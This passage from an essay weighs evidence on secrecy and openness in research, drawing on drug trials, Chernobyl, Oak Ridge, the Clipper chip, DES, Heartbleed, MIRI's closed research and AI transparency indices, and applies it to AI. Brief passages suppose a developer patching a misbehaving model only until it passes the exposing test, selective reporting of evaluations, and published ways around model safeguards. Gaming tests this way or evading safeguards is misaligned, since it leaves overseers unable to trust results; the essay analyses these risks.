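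The orders seem to have kept inventions out of public view. Gross traced 1,143 word stems that first appeared in the titles of patents filed during the war. Stems from secret patents showed no unusual growth in other patents or in Google's scanned books until 1945, when their use jumped and stayed high. This is good evidence that the orders limited publication, but it is poor evidence about espionage, since a foreign agent who stole a design would be unlikely to publish it. Gross also left out patents from the Manhattan Project, whose secrets the Soviet Union learned.

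### Engineered mice and Celera's genes

Two later studies concern restricted access more than secrecy. In both cases anyone could read about the work, but a company controlled what others were allowed to do with it.

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of engineering laboratory mice. Onco mice carry a gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let scientists switch a chosen gene on or off in one type of tissue. DuPont demanded licences from academics and claimed rights over their later discoveries. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that gave academics free licences and a supply of mice from a non-profit laboratory.

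*Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2009) compared 130 articles that had introduced mice covered by the agreements with 2,041 that had introduced other mice. Yearly citations to the affected articles rose by 30% relative to the others. Citations by senior scientists who had not cited the article before rose by 38%, while citations by those who had cited it rose by a statistically insignificant 13%. The citing papers also covered more subjects not previously studied with that mouse.

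Which restriction had gone also mattered. Before the agreements, scientists could barely obtain Cre-lox mice, and easier access more than doubled their citations in basic research journals. Onco mice had already been in circulation, with DuPont's claims on later discoveries attached. When those claims went, citations in applied journals rose by 57%. (The Cre-lox result comes from only 28 articles, so its size is very uncertain.)

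The 30% estimate assumes that citations to both groups of mice would otherwise have followed the same path. Lecture slides by one of the economists, *Économie de la science* (Aghion, 2016), give results without that assumption. With a separate time trend for the affected mice, the immediate gain falls to about 15% and then grows by about 5% a year. The growth is nearly the same for new and previous users, which weakens the evidence that newcomers drove it. The final version of the study (Aghion, Murray and colleagues, 2016) also found that openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This counts against the worry that people stop inventing when they must share.

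The gene study covers a milder restriction. The publicly funded Human Genome Project required its laboratories to post sequences within 24 hours. Celera, a private rival, published its own draft of the genome in 2001. Celera controlled the use of its genes by contract until the public project sequenced the same genes again, which it finished doing by 2003. Anyone could view Celera's data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research. Companies needed a licence to sell anything based on the data, and drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for the database.

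Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, found that 1,682 of 27,882 known genes had spent some time under Celera's control. By 2009 the Celera genes averaged 1.2 scientific publications each, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in 2001. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Celera's contracts do not explain all of that gap. Public laboratories had sequenced genes of known medical importance first, so Celera's were less promising on average. Adjusting for how much scientists had published on each gene before 2001 reduces the gap to between 20% and 30%. Williams then compared Celera genes with one another. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, apparently without favouring the valuable ones. Publication rates soon converged, but scientists continued to know less about the functions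 of the genes released in 2003. The pattern is consistent with a year of restriction causing the loss of a year of research that nobody made up. The differences are modest, however, and reach the usual 5% level of significance only in 2007 and 2008. Williams did not estimate whether competition from Celera made the public project finish sooner. If it did, the company may have sped up genetics overall.

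The secrecy-order, mouse and gene studies all measure follow-on work but don't count errors. Researchers who build on a result may well be the most likely to notice that it is wrong, since their own experiments will fail if it is. But a citation does not show whether its author checked the result.

For AI, whether a 20% to 30% drop in later research is a loss also depends on what that research is about. Everyone would count the drop as a loss if a developer had withheld a safety finding. But Yudkowsky wanted closure to reduce research that builds on capability advances, so a supporter of closure could cite these three studies as evidence that it works.

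### Antidepressants and the missing trials

Evidence on error itself comes from medicine. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but for a long time it could choose which ones to publish. The FDA had a nearly complete record, while doctors who relied on journals saw only a selection from it.

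*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared FDA records with journal articles for 12 antidepressants. The FDA had judged 38 of the 74 trials to be positive, meaning that the drug had clearly beaten a placebo. *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, a critical review of this literature, reports that journals had published all but one of those 38, while 31% of all the trials had never been published. Some negative trials appeared in articles that led with a favourable secondary result and gave the impression of success.

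Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) added four newer drugs in an update with the same title. They measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, the gap between drug and placebo divided by the spread of patients' scores.

| | Older drugs | Newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1987–2002 | 2008–2013 |
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Patients | 12,564 | 13,747 |
| Negative trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
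| Excess effect size in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

For the newer drugs, the effect size was 0.24 in the FDA's records and 0.29 in the journals, so journal readers would have overestimated the benefit by about a fifth.

This complicates LeCun's claim that publication keeps researchers from fooling themselves. Peer reviewers at the journals could criticise only the papers they received, and even rigorous review would not have revealed a trial that a company had withheld. The published literature was wrong even though anyone could read it. The FDA's reviewers did better, without repeating any trials, because they had the full set of results.

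The reviewers' knowledge did not lead to corrections in the journals, however. The 2008 study appeared more than twenty years after the first drug in the comparison won approval, in December 1987. Confidential review can improve the reviewer's decision without correcting the error for anyone else.

The rules changed between the two groups of drugs. From 2005, companies had to register trials in advance, and a 2007 US law required them to report the results. The newer trials fit the idea that registration helped. Turner and colleagues list a registry number for 22 of the 30, and all 22 were published in journals. Six of the eight without a number were not. Even with registration, two trials of desvenlafaxine were published in a form that hid their negative results.

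The before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the improvement. The unregistered trials were probably older, and the newer trials were typically three times as large as those in the first group. Only 15 trials of the newer drugs were negative, so a few companies' habits could have decided the result. Five of the six missing trials tested one drug, vilazodone, while all four negative trials of another, vortioxetine, were published accurately. The comparison also covers only one class of drug, and it concerns how well the drugs worked rather than whether companies hid side effects, which would be the closer parallel to a hidden safety failure.

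### Faster repair and more attacks

The vilazodone trials also show that an error can be found and still go uncorrected for years. The FDA knew of the five negative results before it approved the drug in January 2011. Eleven years later, Turner and colleagues still listed all five as unpublished. By then outsiders knew exactly which results were missing, but they could not make the company publish them.

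Repair is easier to define in software, where the disclosure of a flaw and the release of a patch both have dates. Publicity can shame a slow vendor into acting, but it can also help attackers find the flaw, so the speed of patching does not establish whether disclosure made users safer.

A made-up example shows how the two effects trade off. Suppose a vendor takes 90 days to patch a flaw that only it and the finder know about, and that attackers who have discovered the flaw for themselves exploit it once a day. Users suffer 90 attacks before the patch. If publication makes the vendor finish in 30 days, users are better off only if attackers strike fewer than three times a day during that month. At five attacks a day, the total is 150, and users are worse off even though the vendor worked three times as fast. Put generally, disclosure reduces attacks before the patch if

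(repair time in secret) ÷ (repair time after disclosure) > (attack rate after disclosure) ÷ (attack rate in secret).

The count should also continue after the patch, because attackers can study a patch to learn what it fixed and then target users who have not installed it. An advocate of disclosure could reply that a vendor who expects publicity may write better software in the first place. A comparison of repair times for existing flaws would not measure that benefit.

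A common compromise is to tell the vendor about a flaw first and publish it after a deadline. This gives the vendor a reason to hurry, and attackers learn nothing from the finder in the meantime. If the vendor meets the deadline, this gets most of the speed gained by publishing, with little of the added risk. If the vendor misses it, the finder must either publish a flaw that has no fix or give up the threat that made the deadline effective.

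For AI, the calculation depends heavily on who runs the model. A developer that serves a model from its own computers can change it for every user at once, so publishing a way around its safeguards might do limited harm. If people have already downloaded the weights, the repair time after disclosure may be unlimited, in which case the inequality fails no matter how much pressure the developer is under.

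The attack rate matters much less when the flaw is the model's tendency to misbehave without anyone provoking it. But a company under pressure to repair such a flaw might train the model only until it passes the test that exposed the problem. That would count as a fast repair in any statistics, even though the flaw could remain.

### What carries over to AI

The antidepressant result probably applies best to AI research. A frontier developer runs many tests on a model and can choose which to report, much as drug companies chose among their trials. Outsiders could detect this selection without the computing power to train a model, but they would need all the test results and a list of planned tests written before the developer knew those results. A company could show both to a reviewer in confidence.

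AI evaluations are harder to list than drug trials, though. A trial takes months and has a fixed main outcome, while an engineer can run a new test on a model in an afternoon and change the prompt if the answer looks odd. A register that covered every run would be useless, and one that covered only formal evaluations would let the company decide what counts as formal. The register would also need an authority able to enforce it. Drug companies gave the FDA their bad results because they could not sell the drug otherwise.

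The mouse and gene studies apply less well to AI, because a biologist with an ordinary laboratory can breed a mouse or study a gene, while very few organisations can repeat a frontier training run, and most of those are competitors. If a developer published its full training recipe, the people best able to find mistakes in it would also be best able to use it to build a stronger model. Access to a finished model is closer to access to the mice, since many more researchers can experiment on a model than can train one.

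None of the three studies of follow-on work weighed the danger of sharing a result against the benefits. Scientists who learned more about Celera's genes produced diagnostic tests, and more work on engineered mice benefited nearly everyone. Gross studied inventions that officials thought an enemy could use, but measured only the harms of secrecy and whether the information stayed out of print. The study does not estimate what the enemy would have done with radar designs, so it cannot show whether the secrecy orders were worthwhile.

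It would also be a mistake to apply the percentages directly to AI. The restrictions in these studies lasted from a few months, for the last secrecy orders, to more than five years, for mice developed in the early 1990s, and results in those fields stayed useful for decades. A safety finding about a particular model may lose much of its value once developers replace that model, so delay could do more harm in AI than it did in genetics. But a competitor may discover the same failure in its own systems within weeks, in which case the delay would do very little harm.

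## Case histories of closed and open technical work

Case histories let us trace a single mistake from the person who first noticed it to the person who could have fixed it, which can't be traced through statistics on patents, genes and drug trials. These details matter because correction can fail at several points. Sometimes nobody sees the flaw, sometimes one group sees it and doesn't tell another, and sometimes the people who are told do nothing. Publication is a good way to correct flaws that nobody has noticed, but it may not fix those that managers have decided to accept.

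Cases also mislead easily. A well-documented case shows that a mechanism is real, but not how often it operates. Suppose that one percent of closed projects and one percent of open projects end in disaster. A writer who collected only the closed disasters would wrongly conclude that secrecy made disaster more likely. The public record is skewed too, because people on closed projects seldom disclose the mistakes they quietly correct.

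### The RBMK control rods

On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine. The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design that used water for cooling and graphite to slow neutrons. Soviet engineers had found a dangerous flaw in the design's control rods more than two years earlier. *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), also known as INSAG-7, gives the fullest account. In it, advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised the explanation they had accepted in 1986.

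A control rod slows the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorber, which kept water out of the channel when an operator raised the rod. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so keeping it out meant that raising the rod sped up the reaction more. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower column of water before the absorber had gone far into the core, so the chain reaction at the bottom could speed up for several seconds.

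This mattered little if many rods were already partly inserted, but with nearly all of them at the top, an emergency shutdown could speed up the reaction it was supposed to stop. A Soviet commission cited calculations indicating that, with the equivalent of only seven rods left in the core, inserting the rest would add to the reaction for the first eight seconds. Full insertion took 18 seconds. In the reactor's condition that night, extra steam also increased the power, which made more steam.

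Engineers measured the rod effect in November and December 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the Chernobyl unit that later exploded. In February 1984, the reactor's design institute sent out a letter about the effect, available in an unofficial translation on the history website Forgotten Chernobyl. The institute explained the columns of water and proposed ways to remove them and a limit of 150 fully withdrawn rods. But it called the effect "a known phenomenon" and stressed that nobody had observed it when all the rods dropped together, because some had always been partly inserted.

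The director of the Chernobyl plant was on the mailing list, so designers hiding the flaw from the plant does not fully explain the disaster. According to the IAEA report, the chief design engineer promised to change the design but did not, and nobody added the proposed limits to the operating instructions. Many people apparently believed that the dangerous conditions would never occur. The proposed limit was also faulty. The Soviet commission later found that it would have let operators keep the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core, when the existing rules required 15.

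The operators' ignorance about that 15-rod rule is better evidence of harmful closure. According to NEI Magazine, the rule arose after a 1975 accident at another RBMK plant, near Leningrad. Staff at Chernobyl and elsewhere thought it was meant to keep the power even across the core, and did not realise that it also affected whether an emergency shutdown would work. The IAEA report found that poor communication between operating organisations had left the Chernobyl staff unaware of the nature and causes of the Leningrad accident. On the night of the explosion they broke the rule, probably without knowing by how much. The computer that calculated the margin was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

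Secrecy then delayed the diagnosis. At a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, Soviet scientists blamed the operators and did not mention the rod flaw. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible and repeated it. But the Soviet delegation had handed over data on rod positions and power distribution. Some foreign analysts could not reproduce the surge from those data with steam alone, so they looked for another mechanism and publicly proposed the rod effect. Soviet experts acknowledged it in 1987.

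Outsiders corrected the explanation within about a year, using partial data about a reactor they had never operated. The advisers had met the Soviet experts in person but got it wrong because they relied on their hosts' explanation.

The IAEA report argues that an independent safety review would have exposed the design's faults before the accident. It probably would have, but engineers had already exposed the rod flaw without one. A reviewer would also have needed the authority to keep the reactors shut until someone repaired them. The repair was feasible, since engineers developed a shutdown system after the accident that inserted its rods in 2.5 seconds. (The report still calls critical actions by the operators "most ill judged", and its authors do not claim to know for certain what started the surge.)

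### Uranium at Oak Ridge

During the Second World War, the Manhattan Project enriched uranium for an atomic bomb at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Staff knew only what their own jobs required. Bill Wilcox, a chemist at the plant, recalls in the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.’s Interview* (2006) that they were threatened with prison if they called uranium anything but its codename.

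The best-known account of what went wrong is in *Los Alamos From Below*, by the physicist Richard Feynman, who worked at the New Mexico laboratory that designed the atomic bomb. Army officers knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, so they told the plant's staff to keep less than a certain amount in one place, without explaining why.

The officers had overlooked two physical effects. Water slows neutrons, and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily, so a chain reaction can start in a solution containing far less uranium than a bomb needs. Nearby containers also exchange neutrons, even through a wall. Staff who knew only the limit had no reason to worry about either effect, so they wheeled uranium solution around in large glass containers and stored boxes in one room without considering what was in the next.

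Emilio Segrè, another Los Alamos physicist, noticed some of the danger on a visit, and Feynman went to inspect the plant more thoroughly. The army did not want him to explain the danger to the staff. As Going Postal's *Richard Phillips Feynman* retells it, he replied with a line he had been advised to use, that Los Alamos could not be responsible for the plant's safety unless they knew. The army gave way. (Some retellings exaggerate the danger, including *How Richard Feynman Saved Eastern Tennessee from Getting Nuked*. An accidental chain reaction in a tank would probably have killed people nearby with radiation, without exploding like a bomb.)

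Oak Ridge is a clear case of siloing that hid an error. The staff followed their instructions, and the officers passed on what they thought was enough. Yudkowsky would withhold information from anyone who does not need it, but somebody has to judge who needs it, and the officers at Oak Ridge did not know enough physics to judge well.

However, the correction came from inside the same secret project. Feynman helped without publishing anything or revealing anything to the enemy. He could do so because he had clearance to move between the project's isolated groups and the backing of a laboratory that the army could not ignore.

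Richard Feynman told two stories about the benefits of sharing information within the Manhattan Project. While touring the project's groups in Chicago, he suggested an approach to a problem that had occupied one researcher's group for three months, and the researcher solved it in half an hour. At Los Alamos, the young technicians who ran the calculating machines finished three problems in nine months without knowing what the numbers were for. After they were told, they devised better methods and finished nine problems in three months. Feynman told these as funny stories some thirty years later, so the figures are rough. But they suggest that a secret project can gain a good deal from sharing information among its own staff.

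### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the US government announced the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls strongly but let investigators unlock them with keys the government held. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had designed the system in secret. At the start of a call, each chip sent a Law Enforcement Access Field (LEAF), a 128-bit block containing an encrypted copy of that call's key. The receiving chip would not decrypt anything until it had a LEAF that looked valid.

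Matt Blaze, then a young researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, wanted to know how the chip enforced this. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that the NSA gave him sample encryption cards built on a related chip and agreed that he could publish what he found. The LEAF held 32 bits for the chip's serial number, 80 for the encrypted key and 16 for a checksum. The receiving chip could not verify the serial number or the encrypted key directly, so the system depended entirely on the checksum to test them.

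A 16-bit checksum has 65,536 possible values, so a random 128-bit block would pass about once in that many tries. A user could feed random blocks to a chip until it accepted one, and then send that block at the start of the call. The other chip would accept it too. The call would be strongly encrypted, and an investigator who opened the LEAF would find nothing useful.

Blaze's draft paper put the search at about 28 minutes, too long for someone waiting to make a phone call but short enough for email. A checksum 16 bits longer would have lengthened the search to about three and a half years.

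The government had already invited five outside experts to review the system, with access to the classified design. In *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report*, Brickell, Denning and colleagues (1993) concluded that there was no significant risk of anyone breaking Skipjack, the chip's cipher, for 30 to 40 years. They did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, so they mainly examined how the agency had evaluated the cipher and added some tests. One of the five worked for AT&T on a telephone device that used the chip.

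NSA staff also briefed the reviewers on the LEAF, but parts of the wider system were unfinished, so the reviewers put off judging that system, which is where the flaw Blaze later found was. The reviewers had also accepted that Skipjack should stay secret, partly because anyone who knew the cipher could build devices that evaded the LEAF, but Blaze managed much the same thing without knowing it.

It is less certain that the flaw was a mistake. In a June 1994 reply, reproduced in *NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994), the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintained that the designers had fully understood such attacks. It said industry had wanted no checksum and agreed to one only if the whole field stayed within 128 bits. That left 16 bits for the checksum, which the designers thought adequate for telephones. NIST added that the NSA had already put stronger safeguards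 into the production version of Blaze's card. It also correctly noted that the attack did not expose anyone's calls to eavesdroppers.

If that reply is accurate, the NSA already knew about the weakness Blaze publicised and had accepted it as a compromise on behalf of investigators. The length of the checksum was not secret, although NIST confirmed that the method of creating the LEAF was classified. But the public was being asked to accept a system meant mainly to give investigators access, and it took an outsider to show how easily a user could defeat that purpose. Frankel and Yung, in *Escrow Encryption Systems Visited*, reported further attacks on the actual Clipper design, so the checksum was probably not its only weakness.

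Blaze did this without seeing the classified design. He needed a card with a programmable interface, permission to publish, and an employer that would defend him. Managers at Bell Laboratories defended him, though executives elsewhere in AT&T could not understand why he would publish. He thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper, because it required expensive hardware and a tempting central store of keys.

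Skipjack, the secret cipher, proved better than the system around it. The government declassified it on 24 June 1998. The next day, Biham, Biryukov and colleagues (1998), in *Initial Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm*, described an attack on a version with 16 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble a message. They suspected that Skipjack's margin of safety was not large, and researchers soon extended the attacks to 31 rounds. Nobody has published a practical attack on all 32, so the five reviewers' verdict on the cipher still stands, although they had advised against making it public.

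### DES and the secret attack

The Data Encryption Standard (DES) is stronger evidence that experts working in secret can get things right. IBM designed the cipher in the 1970s with advice from the NSA, and the US government adopted it in 1977. The algorithm was public, but IBM and the NSA did not explain how they had chosen its S-boxes, the tables that substitute one group of bits for another. Critics suspected that the NSA had hidden a weakness in these tables.

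In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the difference changes as it passes through the cipher. Enough pairs can reveal the key. The technique broke several ciphers easily, but DES resisted it surprisingly well. The best version of the attack on DES needed about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) chosen messages, which made it less practical than trying keys one by one.

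Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. The IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to resist it. One of their design rules is that changing a single bit going into a DES S-box always changes at least two bits coming out. Biham and colleagues noticed that Skipjack's table does not follow this rule. The IBM team kept its reasons secret after talking to the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a powerful method for attacking other ciphers.

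For about 16 years, experts working in secret knew something important that academic cryptographers did not, and they used it to protect the public. Outsiders were wrong to suspect the S-boxes, but secrecy had added to their suspicion because they could not tell whether the S-boxes hid a strength or a weakness.

Outsiders were right about the key length, however. DES used a 56-bit key, and the cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman argued in 1977 that a rich organisation could build a machine to try every possible key. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built one for less than $250,000 and found a DES key in under three days. The critics could make this objection in the 1970s because the key length was public. The short key may not have been a mistake from the NSA's point of view, since an agency that breaks codes could have had reasons to prefer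 one.

The secrecy also harmed people who did not use DES. The Japanese company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in 1987, apparently without knowing about differential cryptanalysis, which was soon used to break it. If IBM and the NSA had published the attack in 1974, they would have helped NTT's designers by showing how ciphers fail, but they would also have given a method for breaking weaker ciphers to anyone who wanted to read messages sent with them.

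DES also shows why case histories undercount closed successes. If Coppersmith had not explained the design of the S-boxes, they would still look like a lucky choice. Closed failures may be missing from the record for the same reason, and nobody can tell which group is larger.

### Heartbleed

Mistakes can go unnoticed in open work too. OpenSSL is free software that many websites use to encrypt their connections, and anyone can read its code. In March 2012 its developers released a version that added a feature called a heartbeat. One computer sends another a short message and states how long it is, and the other sends the message back to confirm that the connection still works.

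The code did not check the stated length. An attacker could send a single byte, claim to have sent about 64,000, and receive that byte followed by whatever lay next to it in the server's memory. That memory might include passwords or the keys that protected the whole site. Another OpenSSL developer had reviewed the feature before accepting it but missed the error.

The Heartbleed flaw stayed in OpenSSL's code for about two years and affected around half a million secure websites. In the spring of 2014, a Google engineer and a Finnish security company found it independently at about the same time. The OpenSSL project announced the flaw on 7 April and released a corrected version the same day. Many sites took longer to install the correction, and within days someone used the flaw to steal about 900 taxpayers' identification numbers from the Canada Revenue Agency.

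Anyone was allowed to look for the mistake in OpenSSL, but few people had a reason to. The project had one full-time developer and received about $2,000 a year in donations, while rich companies used the software without paying. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, defend openness in security and apply its lessons to AI, but they repeat the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that open code improves security only if people study it and developers fix it promptly. They also cite the argument that those who benefit from open software lack a proportionate incentive to improve it.

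The RBMK flaw lasted about as long as Heartbleed, from late 1983 to April 1986, but Soviet engineers knew about the rods and did not repair them. Hardly anyone, perhaps nobody, knew about Heartbleed, and the developers repaired it almost as soon as they heard. Openness helped detection less than its advocates might expect, although both eventual discoverers were outsiders. It may have helped repair more, since the developers could not have kept such a flaw quiet for long once outsiders knew about it.

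Heartbleed does not show that closed code would have been safer. Later in 2014, IBM researchers reported a serious flaw that had been in Microsoft's closed Windows software for about 19 years. Two anecdotes are not enough to establish whether open or closed code has more flaws or keeps them longer.

### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018 Nate Soares, executive director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which does alignment research, announced that most of its results would be "nondisclosed-by-default". Staff would keep a result internal unless they decided to release it, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* described MIRI as the first organisation to stop openly publishing all of its findings. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, welcomed the step because it would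 generate data about the consequences of not publishing.

MIRI's announcement describes the purpose of its research as "deconfusion", which means developing concepts clear enough that people can think about a subject without talking nonsense. MIRI had started new projects that used software to test ideas for building AI that people can understand and direct. Soares gave several reasons for keeping this work private.

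The first was that nobody could predict whether an insight about alignment would also make AI more powerful. Soares compared two pieces of mathematics. Interval arithmetic keeps track of the error in a computer's calculations. It makes them more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a result of that kind would be safe. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering the methods that can. MIRI could not tell which kind of insight it would find, and thought it might take years to learn what an insight would lead to.

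Soares also argued that publication inhibited thought. Researchers who expected to share their ideas tended to avoid lines of thinking that might turn out to be dangerous, which made up a large part of the field. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and retreats. This is one of the few direct observations suggesting that secrecy helps research, but it rests on the researchers' own impressions. People who feel free to pursue more ideas may pursue more bad ones, and Soares offered no comparison of the results.

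Finally, he thought that writing for outsiders took time and that they gained little from half-formed ideas. His example was the physicist Michael Faraday, whose intuitions about electromagnetism filled hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams until James Clerk Maxwell expressed them in a few equations. Most scientists could wait for the equations. But the example partly undermines his case. As he tells it, Maxwell found the equations by reading Faraday's work, so if Faraday had kept his notes private, he would have had to find the equations himself.

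Soares expected MIRI's policy of closed research to make it harder to recruit, raise money and get scientific feedback, and he called these drawbacks substantial. He still predicted that the policy would speed up MIRI's research considerably.

Some of the later criticism concerned secrecy between colleagues. A former MIRI researcher described a rule against staff asking one another what they were working on, which concealed even who was on a secret project. The researcher argued that staff could safely have said they were on a secret project without saying which, because outsiders would have learned almost nothing about AI from this, and suspected that the rule served to isolate people. Others replied that such rules are normal in military and intelligence work, or guessed that many researchers had found it easier to say nothing than to remember what they were allowed to say. The former researcher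 answered that the policy had been compulsory.

That exchange is evidence that the policy strained at least one working relationship, but not that it left a technical mistake uncorrected. Oak Ridge is a better reason to worry about such a rule, because the knowledge needed to catch an error there was split between two groups who could not compare what they knew.

By 2022, according to their colleague Rob Bensinger, MIRI's leaders Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and they knew of no new direction promising enough to become MIRI's focus. Bensinger wrote this in the comments under Yudkowsky's post on operational adequacy. He later added that the research had produced some results, but too slowly given how soon the two expected AGI, and that some staff were continuing with it. He noted that neither man had reviewed his wording.

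MIRI was also sharing more of its thinking by then. Bensinger explained that it had become less confident about the best way to make the future go well, and thought progress was more likely if the wider community had more candid conversations. Sharing also took less time away from alignment research, because Yudkowsky and Soares were no longer concentrating on it. Bensinger wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of approaches, so that the field could move to whichever worked best.

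Soares's 2018 reasoning partly supports the change. He acknowledged that the danger of advancing AI capabilities would matter less if AGI was close, because new theoretical ideas would have little time to influence it. Once MIRI's leaders believed AGI was close, their main reason for withholding such ideas was weaker, though Bensinger did not give this as a reason for the change.

Nobody can separate the effect of secrecy on MIRI's research from the difficulty of the work, because no similar group published the same projects. MIRI was attempting something very hard, by methods that most of the field thought unpromising, and its older, more open research had not solved the problem either. MIRI's leaders also recognised that the research was going badly and, unlike the RBMK's designers, allowed a colleague to say so in public.

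Defenders of the policy have made a stronger point, that closing MIRI's research did little to hide its mistakes if nobody was going to look for them. Outsiders had scarcely checked the research when it was open. Most academics and companies took no interest. A few independent thinkers, including Paul Christiano, engaged with it, but they mostly said that they did not see why it would work, without proving that it would fail. Soares often found that people who had read MIRI's papers misunderstood why it had written them.

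Those few readers may still have been valuable. "I do not see why this would work" is useful criticism of a programme whose leaders later decided that it was not working well enough. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, thought poorly of MIRI's research until it read a paper on logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements, and then gave MIRI a substantial grant. The published result let sceptical outsiders change their minds, and a bad one could have confirmed their doubts, but after 2018 outsiders had much less of MIRI's work to judge.

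Secrecy also limited what others could learn from the failure. A researcher who wants to avoid MIRI's dead ends needs to know which ideas it tried, how far each one got and why work on it stopped. Bensinger's comments report the failure without those details. The data Clark hoped for would have to include them, but MIRI's policy made them the part least likely to become public.

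## What AI companies publish, withhold and share with one another

Frontier developers attract much more outside attention than MIRI did. Academics, journalists, rivals and governments want to know how these companies' models fail, but most see only what the companies choose to release.

### What the transparency scores measure

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of how much they disclose, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover the data, computing power and labour that go into a company's main model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens once people use it. The researchers asked companies to report on their own practices, but gathered the information themselves for six of the 13, including Anthropic and xAI.

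A company earns a point for explaining a practice, whether or not the practice is a good one. Google earned one for describing how it tells people that it trains on their data. It tells them partly by linking to its privacy policy when they open an account, according to the *Google Transparency Report* from Stanford CRFM, the university centre behind the index. The point does not depend on whether anyone follows the link.

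The companies averaged just under 41 points, against 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the index's history, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba fell in between, averaging 36.

The fall in scores since 2024 probably overstates how much less the companies disclose. The team rewrote the indicators for 2025, and the project's page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), acknowledges that several became harder to meet. The team also scored xAI and Midjourney for the first time, and they came last. The new criteria could easily account for the 5 points that Anthropic lost and the 6 that Google lost. They are a less convincing explanation for Meta's score, which Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports fell from 60 to 31. At least one company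 clearly withheld what it used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

A few of the indicators matter much more for error correction than the total does. By a rough count, a fifth of the indicators concern tests, incidents or ways to report a fault, while the rest cover matters such as water use and terms of sale. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. Only some companies let third parties test a model before release. No company adequately discloses how much its training data overlap with its test questions, so readers cannot tell whether a high score reflects ability or memory. Companies also publish only some of their results, as happened in the antidepressant journals.

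A company can release a model's weights and still withhold other information about it. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all offered open models but averaged only 30 points. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. It also reports that the four highest-ranked models on 1 September 2026 were closed and the next four were open, and it cites an estimate that open models trail closed ones by about four months on average. Outsiders can therefore experiment on models fairly close to the frontier, but they cannot inspect how the models were trained.

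### Papers, embargoes and late reports

Published papers are another way to measure how closed AI companies are. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. With help from an AI model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as research on safety and reliability, and 383 of those came from the companies.

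The companies publish very different numbers of papers. When Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with its share of a paper's authors, Google DeepMind had 969 generative AI papers and Microsoft 369, while Meta and OpenAI had 64 each and Anthropic 62. Meta's figure is probably too low, because the team did not collect papers from its website. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', so on this evidence companies do not neglect safety in what they publish. But only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with high-risk areas such as medicine, persuasion and misinformation, where companies hold most of the data on how people use their models.

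Strauss and colleagues also found some evidence that fewer AI papers of all kinds were published in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep fall at Google DeepMind. They did not show a decline specific to safety papers. DeepMind was also turning from a research laboratory into the maker of a product, Gemini, which could have left its staff with less to publish. Researchers have no equivalent of the FDA's files to compare with the number of published papers, so they cannot tell how many finished papers a company withheld.

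In April 2025 the Financial Times reported a more direct cause, which is summarised in *On closed-door AI safety research*, an essay written that year by a participant in MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. According to the newspaper, DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers had to convince several members of staff before they could publish. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company had become especially wary of papers that might help competitors, or that made Gemini look less capable or less safe than rivals such as GPT-4.

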